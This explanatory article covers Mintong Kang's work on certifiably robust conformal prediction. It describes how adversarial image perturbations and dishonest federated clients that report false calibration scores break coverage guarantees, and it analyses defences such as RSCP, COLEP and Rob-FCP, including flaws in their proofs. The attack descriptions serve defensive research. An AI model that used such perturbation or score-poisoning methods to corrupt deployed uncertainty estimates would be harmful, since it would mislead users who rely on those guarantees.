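# Mintong Kang's work on robust and certifiable conformal prediction

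## What conformal prediction guarantees and how the guarantee fails

Mintong Kang is a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, advised by Bo Li, and a student researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Kang's web page. Most of Kang's research concerns attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In a group of 2024 papers on conformal prediction and related methods, Kang studies how much of a statistical guarantee still holds when someone attacks the assumptions behind it.

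Conformal prediction expresses the uncertainty in a model's output as a set of possible answers. A classifier that reads an X-ray normally returns one diagnosis, perhaps with a probability that nobody has checked. With conformal prediction, it returns a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, say 90 percent. The user doesn't need to know how the model works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) says the method is appealing because modern learning algorithms are hard to analyse directly, and it gives exact guarantees for finite samples without that analysis. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be large.

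### From scores to sets

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on one part of the data. For an input x it outputs a probability for every possible label.
2. Take n labelled examples that the classifier has never seen, the calibration set. Give each a non-conformity score, a number that is high when the true label fits the classifier's output badly.
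3. Sort the n scores in increasing order and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, score every possible label and keep each label that scores at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.

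Two scores matter for Kang's papers. The simple score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced the adaptive score. This score adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above the given label, then adds a random fraction u of that label's own probability, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the same three labels and u = 0.5, the adaptive scores are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95.

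The simple score applies the same probability cut-off to every input. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that it gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. The adaptive score adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability is high enough, so inputs with less certain predictions get larger sets. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, which real classifiers only approximate, the adaptive score of the true label would have the same distribution for every input, and coverage would be even across inputs.

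Anyone who implements the rule as the papers word it could count the scores from the wrong end. Romano and colleagues write "largest" at step 3, and two of Kang's papers repeat the word: *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), on altered inputs, and *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), on dishonest calibration data. When a high score means a bad fit, the count has to start from the smallest score. The 900th largest of 999 scores is the 100th smallest, and using it as the threshold would cover the true label about 10 percent of the time.

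### Why it works, and for whom

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population have this property, though exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. When the score of the new case's true label is added to the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to have any rank among the resulting 1,000. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that score is among the 900 smallest, which has probability 900/1,000. This result does not depend on the quality of the classifier. In general, if no two scores tie, coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90 and 90.1 percent.

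This probability is an average over test cases, so coverage can be much lower for some cases than for others. Suppose nine tenths of patients are easy cases with 95 percent coverage and the remaining tenth are hard cases with 45 percent. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so a 90 percent guarantee holds even though a doctor who sees only hard cases would find that the prediction sets miss the true label more than half the time. Romano and colleagues would prefer a guarantee for each particular input, but this is known to be impossible without strong assumptions about the data. In their simulations with a single cut-off on the label's probability, coverage fell well below the target on the worst-covered slice of the data, even when the classifier used the true probabilities.

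The user can guarantee coverage for each class by computing a separate threshold from that class's calibration examples, but each threshold is then computed from fewer examples. With ten equally common classes, 999 examples become about 100 per class. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine examples has no finite threshold, so its label has to go into every set.

The guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. A user calibrates only once, so the resulting threshold may give coverage slightly above or below the target. For independent data without ties, the true coverage of a threshold from 999 examples varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. This variation is small, but still too large for one calibration run to support a certificate quoted to a tenth of a percent.

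### Two ways to break the assumption

An attacker can alter the test image. Because the calibration images are clean, the altered image's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. The attacker can raise the true label's score above the threshold, which removes that label from the prediction set.

The changes can be tiny. Researchers usually limit an attack by its ℓ2 norm δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, and a change of δ = 0.125 spread evenly moves each by about 0.002. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) tested coverage under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The attack was projected gradient descent, which changes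 the image step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying within the limit. Sets built for 90 percent coverage with the simple score contained the true label in 27.27 percent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 29.24 percent on CIFAR-100, both with δ = 0.125, and in 38.02 percent on ImageNet, with δ = 0.25.

Coverage falls even more steeply on German traffic signs. Kang's conference slides on COLEP report that ordinary conformal prediction under attack has a coverage of 31.18 percent at δ = 0.125, 4.84 percent at 0.25 and 0.28 percent at 0.5. The stated coverage is still 90 percent.

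The other route corrupts the calibration scores and leaves the test input alone. This becomes possible when several institutions calibrate a shared model together without pooling their records. Kang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose data contain wrong or invented medical information, through negligence or on purpose. If 199 of the 999 scores are invented zeros, the 900th smallest score overall is only the 701st smallest of the 800 genuine ones, and coverage falls to 701/801, about 87.5 percent. If the 199 false scores are all ones instead, the 900th smallest is one of them. When scores cannot exceed 1, every label then passes, so coverage is 100 percent but the prediction sets are useless because they contain every label.

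So lying low costs coverage and lying high costs usefulness. A check on coverage alone would miss the second kind of sabotage.

### Limiting the effect of a small change

Defending against altered inputs requires a limit on how far an attack can move a score, but a useful limit is usually too hard to compute directly for a deep neural network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model's output at x with its average output over many copies of x with random Gaussian noise added. Two slightly different images produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so the model's average outputs for them cannot be far apart.

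Let g be the average at the clean input, for any model output between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. After any change of ℓ2 norm at most δ, the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − δ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Take g = 0.9, δ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and δ/σ is 0.5, so the ends are Φ(0.78) = 0.78 and Φ(1.78) = 0.96. No attack within the limit can push the smoothed probability below 0.78.

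The bound holds for any model because it covers the worst case, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane perpendicular to the attack. Real networks are often less sensitive than this, which makes the bound loose. More noise narrows the interval (σ = 1 gives 0.85 to 0.94), but it also obscures the image and makes the classifier perform worse.

Gendler and colleagues used this bound to build the first conformal method with a guarantee against such attacks, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). RSCP averages the non-conformity score over noise and applies Φ⁻¹ to the result. An attack can raise this transformed score by at most δ/σ. The user calibrates on clean data as usual, adds δ/σ to the threshold, and keeps every label whose score is at or below the new threshold. If the true label would have passed the old threshold on the clean input, it passes the new one on the attacked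 input. Coverage therefore stays at least 1 − α for every attack within the limit.

Raising the threshold makes the prediction sets larger. For example, if the ordinary threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.80 and δ/σ = 0.5, the raised threshold corresponds to 0.91, so the set also includes every label with an average score between the two. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, sets were smallest when σ was about twice δ.

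The same bound also gives a minimum for coverage under attack when the user keeps the ordinary threshold with smoothed scores. If the 850th smallest calibration score lies at least δ/σ below the 900th, coverage under attack is at least 850/1,000. This minimum, called certified coverage, is proved for every attack within the limit, but the user learns its value only after calibrating. In the experiments with the simple score, smoothing alone brought measured coverage under attack to between 86.78 and 88.12 percent on the three collections. RSCP, which also raises the threshold, reached slightly above 90 percent.

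### The gap between the proof and the program

The guarantee assumes that the user knows the exact average over the noise. A computer can only estimate it, and Gendler and colleagues did so with 256 noisy copies per image, or 64 for ImageNet. They left a bound on the estimation error to future work, so the theorem does not apply to the procedure people actually run, which has good measured coverage but no proof.

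In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), two of whom had also worked on RSCP, pointed out the flaw and explained why the obvious repair, bounding the error of each calibration score separately, fails. The threshold depends on every score, so all the bounds must hold at once. If the errors are independent, bounding each of 10,000 scores with 99.9 percent confidence gives a joint confidence of 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 percent.

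Their repair, RSCP+, treats the estimate itself as the score. Estimated scores are exchangeable too, provided the user estimates all of them in the same way with independent noise, so ordinary calibration is valid for them without any error bound. The exact average comes in only to link the new case's clean score with its attacked score. That takes two error bounds instead of 10,000. Each uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample mean strays from the true mean. With N noisy copies, the error exceeds b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) in a given direction with probability at most β. The user pays for the two possible failures by calibrating at level 1 − α + 2β, and keeps a label if its estimated score is at most

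Φ(Φ⁻¹(t + b) + δ/σ) + b,

where t is the threshold from the estimated scores. The noise at test time has to be fresh, since an attacker who knew the draws in advance could aim at the error itself.

The correction to the level is small: with β = 0.001 and 999 calibration examples, the user takes the 902nd smallest score instead of the 900th. The term b has a much larger effect. For 256 copies it is 0.116, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the earlier threshold of 0.80 and δ/σ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.97 + 0.116, which is more than 1, so every label passes. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction set is uninformative. The same happens for any threshold above about 0.64. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the corrected method with either of the two scores unmodified returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

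To make the sets small enough to be useful again, they changed the score. Raising a threshold enlarges the sets most when many scores lie close to it, so they moved scores away from it. They replaced each score with its rank among 500 further held-out examples, scaled from 0 to 1, then passed the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.9. A rank of 0.89 becomes roughly 0.02, and a rank of 0.91 becomes roughly 0.98. Because the order of the scores stays the same, this would make no difference to ordinary conformal prediction, but it makes a large difference with smoothing. Starting from the simple score, the average set shrank to 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.06 on CIFAR-100. Training the classifier to suit the whole procedure reduced the CIFAR-100 average further, to 18.30. The ImageNet sets still contained all 1,000 labels. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one that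 uses the observed variance reduced their average size to 59.12.

Using more noisy copies also helps, because b is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Going from 256 to 4,096 copies lowers b to 0.029, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the average prediction set from 2.29 to 1.82 labels, but it requires sixteen times as many runs of the classifier per image.

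## Certifying prediction sets when the input may be altered

Kang and colleagues designed COLEP to give a stronger certificate than RSCP's by adding facts about the classes, such as that stop signs are octagonal. An attacker who wants a speed limit sign to pass for a stop sign then has to fool both a shape detector and the classifier with one small change to the image.

### Correcting a classifier with rules

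COLEP starts from a main classifier, which gives every class a probability, and several knowledge models. Each knowledge model is a neural network that estimates the probability that the image contains one concept, such as an octagonal shape or a red border. Rules of the form "A implies B" connect the classes to the concepts, and each rule has a weight w.

COLEP then scores every combination of yes and no answers (stop sign or not, octagon or not). The score is the product of the probabilities that the models assign to the combination's answers, multiplied by e^w for each rule that the combination satisfies. COLEP rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The corrected probability of a class is the sum of the rescaled scores for all combinations in which the answer for that class is yes.

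Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a speed limit sign so that the main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. The octagon detector isn't fooled and gives 0. The rule is "stop sign implies octagon", with w = 1.5, the weight in the experiments. Only two combinations have any probability. "Stop sign, no octagon" has 0.9 and breaks the rule. "No stop sign, no octagon" has 0.1 and satisfies it, so COLEP multiplies it by e^1.5, about 4.48. The corrected probability of a stop sign is

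0.9 / (0.1 × 4.48 + 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

The rule weakens the wrong answer without overturning it. That would take a weight above 2.2.

A probabilistic circuit carries out this calculation. It is a graph whose leaves hold the models' probabilities, whose product nodes multiply their inputs, and whose sum nodes add theirs with weights. One pass through the graph gives exact totals in time proportional to the number of nodes, provided that the inputs of each product node have no variables in common and the inputs of each sum node all cover the same variables. Earlier systems used Markov logic networks, where computation time grows exponentially with the number of knowledge models, or faster approximations that introduce errors.

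The number of nodes can itself be large. The circuit in the appendix has one product node per combination, which makes 65,536 (2^16) for 12 classes and four shapes. The method is fast only if the rules fall into small groups that the program can sum separately. In practice, the overhead on traffic signs was slight, at 13.5 milliseconds per pass against 13.2 for a standard model.

COLEP uses one circuit for each type of knowledge (shape, colour, content) and averages their results, with weights that depend on how well each circuit does on the calibration set. Strictly speaking, this breaks exchangeability, because the calibration examples affect how scores are computed and the new case does not. With three or four weights and about 1,000 examples, the effect is probably small, and a user can remove it by choosing the weights on separate data.

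### Why the direction of a rule matters

Suppose an attacker alters a real stop sign so that the main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of only 0.2, while the octagon detector correctly gives 1. Both remaining combinations satisfy the rule, so COLEP multiplies both by 4.48 and the corrected probability is still 0.2. A rule of the form "class implies attribute" can never raise the probability of its class, because only combinations that include the class can violate it. Raising the probability requires a rule in the other direction, such as "the word STOP implies stop sign". If a detector for the word gives 1, this rule raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.53.

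This limits two of the paper's theorems, which conclude that COLEP very probably has higher coverage and accuracy than the main classifier alone. Both assume that the corrections raise the probability of the right class on average and lower the probability of wrong ones. In the formula for the increase in the right class's probability, rules from class to attribute contribute zero or less, so the assumption also requires rules from attribute to class. Kang and colleagues describe both kinds, but all the rules they quote from their experiments run from class to attribute.

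Another weakness of the proofs is that they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the chance that a single case moves the wrong way, and that chance does not shrink as the number of cases grows. The theorems give a reason to expect good rules to help, but the evidence that they do has to come from the experiments.

### Carrying the smoothing bound through the circuit

An attacker can also target the knowledge models. COLEP therefore smooths every model separately to get a range for its output, and Theorem 1 combines these ranges into a range for the corrected probability. Within each sum in the formula, raising a given model's output moves the result in a known direction, so it is enough to set each output to the worst end of its range.

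The table shows this calculation for the stop sign rule with w = 1.5 and δ/σ = 0.5. The octagon detector gives 0.95 for the real stop sign and 0.05 for the speed limit sign.

| Clean image | Probability of "stop sign", main classifier alone | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.90 (range 0.78 to 0.96) | 0.90 (range 0.76 to 0.96) |
| Speed limit sign | 0.10 (range 0.04 to 0.22) | 0.03 (range 0.01 to 0.08) |

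The rule does little for the true label, whose lower limit drops slightly. But an attacker can no longer push "stop sign" above 0.08 on a picture of a speed limit sign, which helps keep wrong labels out of the prediction set. In larger circuits the range is wider than necessary, because the theorem's calculation can use the upper end of a model's range in one part of the fraction and the lower end in another, although no single image could produce both values.

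### Two certificates

COLEP runs a separate yes/no conformal test for each class instead of computing one threshold for all classes, and the final set contains every class for which "yes" passes. Every test uses all the calibration examples. In the test for stop signs, the correct answer is "yes" for stop signs and "no" for everything else. If p is the corrected probability of the class, "yes" scores 1 − p + up and "no" scores p + u(1 − p), with u random as in the adaptive score.

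Theorem 2 gives a coverage guarantee for enlarged sets. The user gives each calibration example the worst score that an attack within the limit could produce, and computes the thresholds from these scores. A new image gets its ordinary score, whether or not it has been attacked. Since the attacked score of the correct answer cannot exceed its worst-case score, each yes/no test keeps a coverage of at least 1 − α. The worst-case bounds take a lot of computation, but the user computes them only once, offline, during calibration. Kang and colleagues note that a user could instead calibrate normally and compute the worst case for each new image.

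Theorem 3 gives a certified coverage for prediction sets of ordinary size. For each class, it finds the largest share of worst-case calibration scores that lie at or below the ordinary threshold, then takes the lowest of these shares. This number depends on the calibration set, so a corollary subtracts a margin for chance. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points, which lowers a certified coverage of 85 percent to about 82.5 percent.

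Kang and colleagues also allow for the error in estimating the smoothed averages by calibrating at level 1 − α + 2β, as Yan and colleagues do. But 2β covers only the interval for one probability, and the corrected probability depends on the intervals for all the classes and concepts in the circuit. With 30 intervals and β = 0.001, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 6 percent, rather than 0.2 percent. Dividing β by 30 would fix this, and would raise the Hoeffding term for 100,000 noisy copies only from 0.006 to 0.007.

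### What the experiments measured

The tests used three image collections: 12 types of German traffic sign from GTSRB, the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, and 50 kinds of animal from AwA2. Kang and colleagues wrote 28, 30 and 187 rules for them, respectively. The animal rules cover diet, fur colour, appearance and the wider family. Each calibration set had about 1,000 images, and the target coverage was 90 percent.

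To measure certified coverage, Kang and colleagues took 100,000 noisy copies of each image and compared COLEP with RSCP at δ = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. COLEP had higher certified coverage in every comparison. Its lead was up to 12 percent on GTSRB, 9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 14 percent on AwA2, according to the published abstract. On traffic signs, colour rules helped most, probably because networks detect colours more reliably than shapes, but using all the rules together worked better than using any one type.

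They also attacked the enlarged sets directly. Under projected gradient descent with δ = 0.25, both methods stayed above 90 percent on all three collections, and COLEP had higher coverage with smaller sets. The results were similar under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks:

| Collection | RSCP: coverage, average set size | COLEP: coverage, average set size |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 96.8%, 2.36 labels | 97.0%, 2.13 labels |
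| CIFAR-10 | 91.0%, 3.56 labels | 92.3%, 2.55 labels |
| AwA2 | 92.3%, 5.98 labels | 95.2%, 4.57 labels |

The gain on traffic signs is modest. The paper also gives the same four GTSRB figures for the gradient attack, which is unlikely for two different attacks, so one set may be a copying error. The gradient attack on COLEP targeted the main classifier and the knowledge models through their own training losses, and an attack on the final corrected probability might be stronger.

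In their conference slides, Kang and colleagues also reported coverage on GTSRB at the three attack strengths. Conformal prediction with smoothing covered 83, 75 and 55 percent of cases, and COLEP covered 95, 93 and 88 percent. These figures are probably for ordinary sets, because RSCP's enlarged sets covered far more than 75 percent at δ = 0.25. If they were for enlarged sets, COLEP's 88 percent would fall short of the guarantee.

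Kang and colleagues name two practical limits. Someone has to train the knowledge models, and someone who knows the field has to write the rules. The rules are easy to get wrong. One of their example rules for German road signs is that speed limit signs are square, but in Germany they are round.

### The step from single classes to the whole set

Theorems 2 and 3 both rest on a claim about how the yes/no tests combine. The paper concludes that if each test is wrong with probability at most α, the final set misses the true label with probability at most α, and more generally that the overall error is at most the largest error of any single test. Kang and colleagues count it as an advantage that they avoid adding the errors up. The preprint, posted on 17 March 2024, shows no later revision, and no published correction or reply appears to address this step, but the algebra is short enough to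 check directly.

The set misses the true label when the true class is j and test j is wrong. Adding up over the classes gives

P(miss) = Σ P(Y = j and test j is wrong) = Σ P(Y = j) × P(test j is wrong, given Y = j).

The last expression is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest error *given that the class is present*. Calibration on all examples together controls only how often test j is wrong over all cases. For a rare class, this rate can be low even if the test fails every time the class appears. In general, the overall error rates imply only that P(miss) is at most their sum.

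A small example without any attack shows the difference. Suppose there are 20 equally common classes, and a classifier always ranks the true class first, giving it probability 0.4 and each other class about 0.03. Let the score be 1 minus the probability of the answer, and set α = 0.1. In the test for any one class, the correct answer is "no" for 95 percent of the calibration examples, with a score of 0.03, and "yes" for the other 5 percent, with a score of 0.6. The threshold at the 90 percent level is therefore 0.03. For a new image, "yes" scores 0.6 for the true class and 0.97 for every other class, so no class passes and every prediction set is empty. Each test is wrong only 5 percent of the time, within the promised 10 percent, but the 20 error rates add up to 100 percent and coverage is zero.

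COLEP's randomised score makes the failure in this example less severe but does not remove it, since coverage would be about 77 percent. With a poor classifier that always gave the true class a probability of 0.04, coverage would be zero under that score too, although a conformal guarantee is supposed to hold for any classifier.

The three experiments have 12, 10 and 50 classes, so at α = 0.1 their permitted errors sum to 1.2, 1 and 5. The correct general bound therefore guarantees nothing in any of them.

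There are several ways to repair the method:

- The user can calibrate each class only on its own examples, which works with worst-case scores as well. But 1,000 calibration images over 50 animals leave about 20 per class.
- The user can choose error levels for the tests that add up to α. With 50 classes each test gets 0.002, so the threshold is the 999th of 1,000 scores, which will tend to make the sets large.
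- The user can score each calibration example only for its true class and pool these scores into one threshold. This is ordinary split conformal prediction with corrected probabilities. It needs no change to the rules or the circuits, and it keeps all 1,000 examples.

The third is probably the best choice for anyone who doesn't need a guarantee for each class.

The gains of 12, 9 and 14 percent over RSCP therefore compare different quantities. RSCP's figure is a lower bound on how often the set contains the true label, while COLEP's is a lower bound on how often the worst of its yes/no tests is right, and the right answer to those tests is usually "no". For the results on coverage and set size under attack, however, Kang and colleagues counted how often the true label was in the set. Those results support COLEP as a defence against the attacks they tried, on data where the classifier was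 good. They do not show that a repaired COLEP would still have the smaller sets, since a repair changes the thresholds, but this could be tested with the public code.

### Later methods

Work since COLEP has mostly tried to make certificates more general or require less computation, without using hand-written rules. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces smoothing with neural network verification, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region. The user can run the verifier at calibration or on each new input. The method also handles regression, as well as attacks bounded by the largest change to any pixel or by the sum of the changes, whereas RSCP and COLEP certify only against attacks bounded in the ℓ2 norm.

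*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input. Like COLEP, it offers two certificates, one that enlarges the prediction sets and one that bounds the coverage of ordinary sets. The second certificate uses an extra held-out data set and gives both upper and lower limits on coverage under attack.

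Smoothing also now takes much less computation. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) measures the share of noisy copies on which a label passes a fixed cut-off, and calibrates how large that share must be. Protecting against attack then takes one calculation for the whole procedure instead of one per image. If the required share is 0.60 and δ/σ = 0.5, the user lowers it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 0.5), about 0.40. With about 150 noisy copies, the method produces smaller sets than earlier methods did with about 10,000.

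Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one, with smaller average sets than methods that use about 100. They certify the coverage of the procedure rather than the individual scores. A set built from a noisy image either contains the true label or does not, so the smoothing bound applies to the probability that it does. With δ/σ = 0.5, a procedure that covers 96.3 percent of clean images after adding noise still covers at least 90 percent under attack. The method has no average to estimate, so it avoids the problem that Yan and colleagues found in RSCP.

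Both methods accept any model, including a classifier with COLEP's circuits attached. A user with good rules could apply either method to the corrected probabilities and get a valid certificate without Theorem 1 or the separate class tests. Research on making certification more efficient continues. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes efficient proxy certificates with marginal guarantees, which hold on average over cases.

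## Calibrating across institutions when some report false scores

COLEP assumes that the calibration data are genuine. When several hospitals supply those data, none can check the others' figures. Kang and colleagues developed Rob-FCP for this case. It looks for hospitals whose scores don't resemble the rest and leaves them out of the calibration.

### Calibration without pooling records

Suppose ten hospitals have trained one diagnostic model by federated learning, in which each trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. They now need a common threshold. Lu and colleagues extended conformal prediction to this setting in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Each hospital, or client, scores its own held-out cases and sends the server a summary of the scores. The server estimates the threshold from these summaries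 without receiving any patient records.

Hospitals treat different patients, so their cases aren't exchangeable. Lu and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker condition, partial exchangeability. A new patient has to be exchangeable only with the calibration cases of one hospital, and each hospital is weighted roughly by its number of cases. With N scores from K hospitals, the server takes the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉, and coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + K/(N + K). For ten hospitals with 1,000 cases each and α = 0.1, coverage is between 90 and 90.1 percent, plus or minus the error from working with summaries. This is an average over the hospitals, so any one of them may have lower coverage.

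### How much damage false scores do

A Byzantine client may report anything at all, by malice or by fault. In the earlier example, where about a fifth of the scores were invented zeros, coverage fell to 87.5 percent. More generally, let m be the share of all scores that are false zeros. Of the 90 percent of scores at or below the threshold, only 0.9 − m are genuine, out of a genuine total of 1 − m, so coverage falls to

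(0.9 − m)/(1 − m).

This gives 88.9 percent at m = 0.1 and 83.3 percent at m = 0.4. When 40 percent of clients reported false scores, Kang and colleagues measured between 80.5 and 83.7 percent on five data sets.

False scores of 1 do far more harm per lying client. When the fraction m of clients that lie is below 0.1, these scores raise coverage to 0.9/(1 − m) and enlarge the prediction sets. Above 0.1, every label enters the set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the average set had 147 labels when 10 percent of clients lied, 199 when 20 percent did, and all 200 when 30 percent did.

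The names of these attacks can mislead readers comparing papers. Kang and colleagues call the attack that lowers coverage a "coverage attack" and describe it as reporting scores of 1, but with a non-conformity score that would raise coverage. Their measurements fit the opposite direction, which is the one used here. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, get the direction right but swap the names, so their "coverage attack" consists of reporting false scores of 1.

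### Finding the liars

Rob-FCP has five steps. For now, suppose the server knows that K_b of the K clients are honest and K_m are lying.

1. Each client divides the score range into H bins and reports the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The server computes the distance between every pair of these histograms. The experiments use the ℓ2 distance.
3. It gives each client a maliciousness score, the mean distance to its K_b − 1 nearest clients.
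4. It keeps the K_b clients with the lowest maliciousness scores.
5. It computes the threshold from their histograms alone.

If five hospitals use four bins and two of them report only zeros, each hospital's maliciousness score is its mean distance to its two nearest neighbours.

| Hospital | Share of scores in each bin | Maliciousness score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.58, 0.26, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.04 |
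| C | 0.62, 0.22, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (lying) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
| E (lying) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 |

D and E agree perfectly with each other, but that isn't enough to give them low scores. A dishonest client has only K_m − 1 other dishonest clients to match, so as long as dishonest clients are the minority, at least K_b − K_m of its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours are honest. To get a low score, it has to resemble an honest client, and then it can do little damage.

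The proof for Rob-FCP depends on summing over nearest neighbours, but Lari and colleagues describe the method as summing over the K_b − 1 *farthest* clients. In this example, the farthest-neighbour rule would exclude honest B and one liar but keep the other liar, because the distances between honest hospitals and liars count against both groups. That rule can still work when there are few liars.

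### When nobody knows how many are lying

In practice the server has to estimate K_b, the number of honest clients. Kang and colleagues rank the clients by maliciousness score and try every cut. For each cut, they fit a multivariate Gaussian to the histograms below it and compare the average log-likelihood of those histograms with that of the rest. The cut with the largest difference gives the estimate. The procedure starts from a guess of K/2 honest clients and can repeat with each new estimate.

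Their Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability that the estimate is exactly right, and the bound approaches 1 as the dishonest clients' histograms move away from the honest average. It assumes that honest histograms are independent draws from one Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix. But the full matrix is singular because histogram shares add up to 1, and fitting 100 bins to 60 clients also makes it singular. An implementation therefore has to drop a bin or adjust the matrix, and dropping one bin isn't enough when there are few clients. The proof also omits a factor of K_b when it applies a bound to all honest clients at once, so the stated bound is too high. The estimator is better seen as a heuristic with good test results.

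Coverage falls when the server wrongly guesses the share of clients that are lying. Kang and colleagues tested guesses from 5 to 45 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, with lying clients reporting zeros. The caption of their results gives the true share as both 40 and 25 percent, but the formula above shows that it was 25 percent. If 25 percent lie and the server removes only 5 percent, liars make up 20 of the remaining 95 clients and coverage should be 87.3 percent, close to the measured 86.8 percent. If 40 percent were lying, it should have been 84.2 percent. Coverage was 90.8 percent at the correct guess and 88.0 percent at a guess of 45 percent, where the server also discards honest clients.

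With false scores, underestimating the share of clients who lie would be much worse. If 25 percent lie and the server guesses 15 percent, nearly 12 percent of the remaining clients are liars, which is enough to put every label in every prediction set. A server that is unsure should probably guess high.

### Results with 40 percent of clients lying

Besides Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), images of tissue samples (PathMNIST) and brain recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS). The model sorts the brain recordings into sleep stages. The clients had different mixes of labels. In a third attack, dishonest clients added Gaussian noise to their true scores. The table shows coverage and average set size when the server knows the number of dishonest clients.

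| Data | No liars | False zeros, no defence | False zeros, Rob-FCP | False ones, Rob-FCP | Noise, Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2%, 1.83 | 80.5%, 1.28 | 89.9%, 1.78 | 90.2%, 1.80 | 92.3%, 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8%, 2.31 | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 | 89.2%, 2.35 | 92.1%, 2.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.9%, 42.35 | 82.5%, 27.84 | 90.3%, 43.47 | 90.4%, 43.68 | 92.8%, 54.91 |
| SHHS | 89.7%, 1.35 | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
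| PathMNIST | 90.1%, 1.36 | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 | 90.0%, 1.34 | 92.6%, 1.59 |

Rob-FCP restores almost exactly the result obtained without dishonest institutions when the false scores are zeros or ones. Noise is harder to detect. On Tiny-ImageNet, noise enlarged the undefended prediction sets to 61.50 labels, and Rob-FCP removed only about a third of the excess. When the server had to estimate the number of dishonest institutions, coverage on the five data sets was between 88.8 and 93.7 percent across the three attacks.

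The number of bins matters only at the extremes. On Tiny-ImageNet, coverage was 71.8 percent with 2 bins, between 88.8 and 90.7 percent with 10, 100 or 1,000, and 80.3 percent with 10,000. Two bins are too coarse to locate the threshold accurately. With 10,000, most bins hold few scores or none, so histograms from honest institutions differ by chance. According to the caption, this test used the noise attack with 40 percent of institutions reporting false scores, but no bin count reproduces the 92.8 percent in the table above, so the description of either this test or the table is probably wrong.

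A careful dishonest client would report scores closer to those of honest clients than false zeros or ones. Kang and colleagues tried a mimic attack, in which each dishonest client copies the score statistics of a randomly chosen honest client. Coverage on Tiny-ImageNet stayed between 88.3 and 91.4 percent even without a defence. But copying at random doesn't push the threshold in any particular direction. A stronger test would have all the dishonest clients copy the honest client with the lowest scores, or stay just under the distance at which Rob-FCP would remove them. For attacks like these, a user has to rely on the theorem.

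### The certificate in numbers

Theorem 1 states that, with confidence 1 − β, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most the sum of three penalties. One is the error from summarising scores in bins. Another reflects real differences between honest clients. The main penalty is

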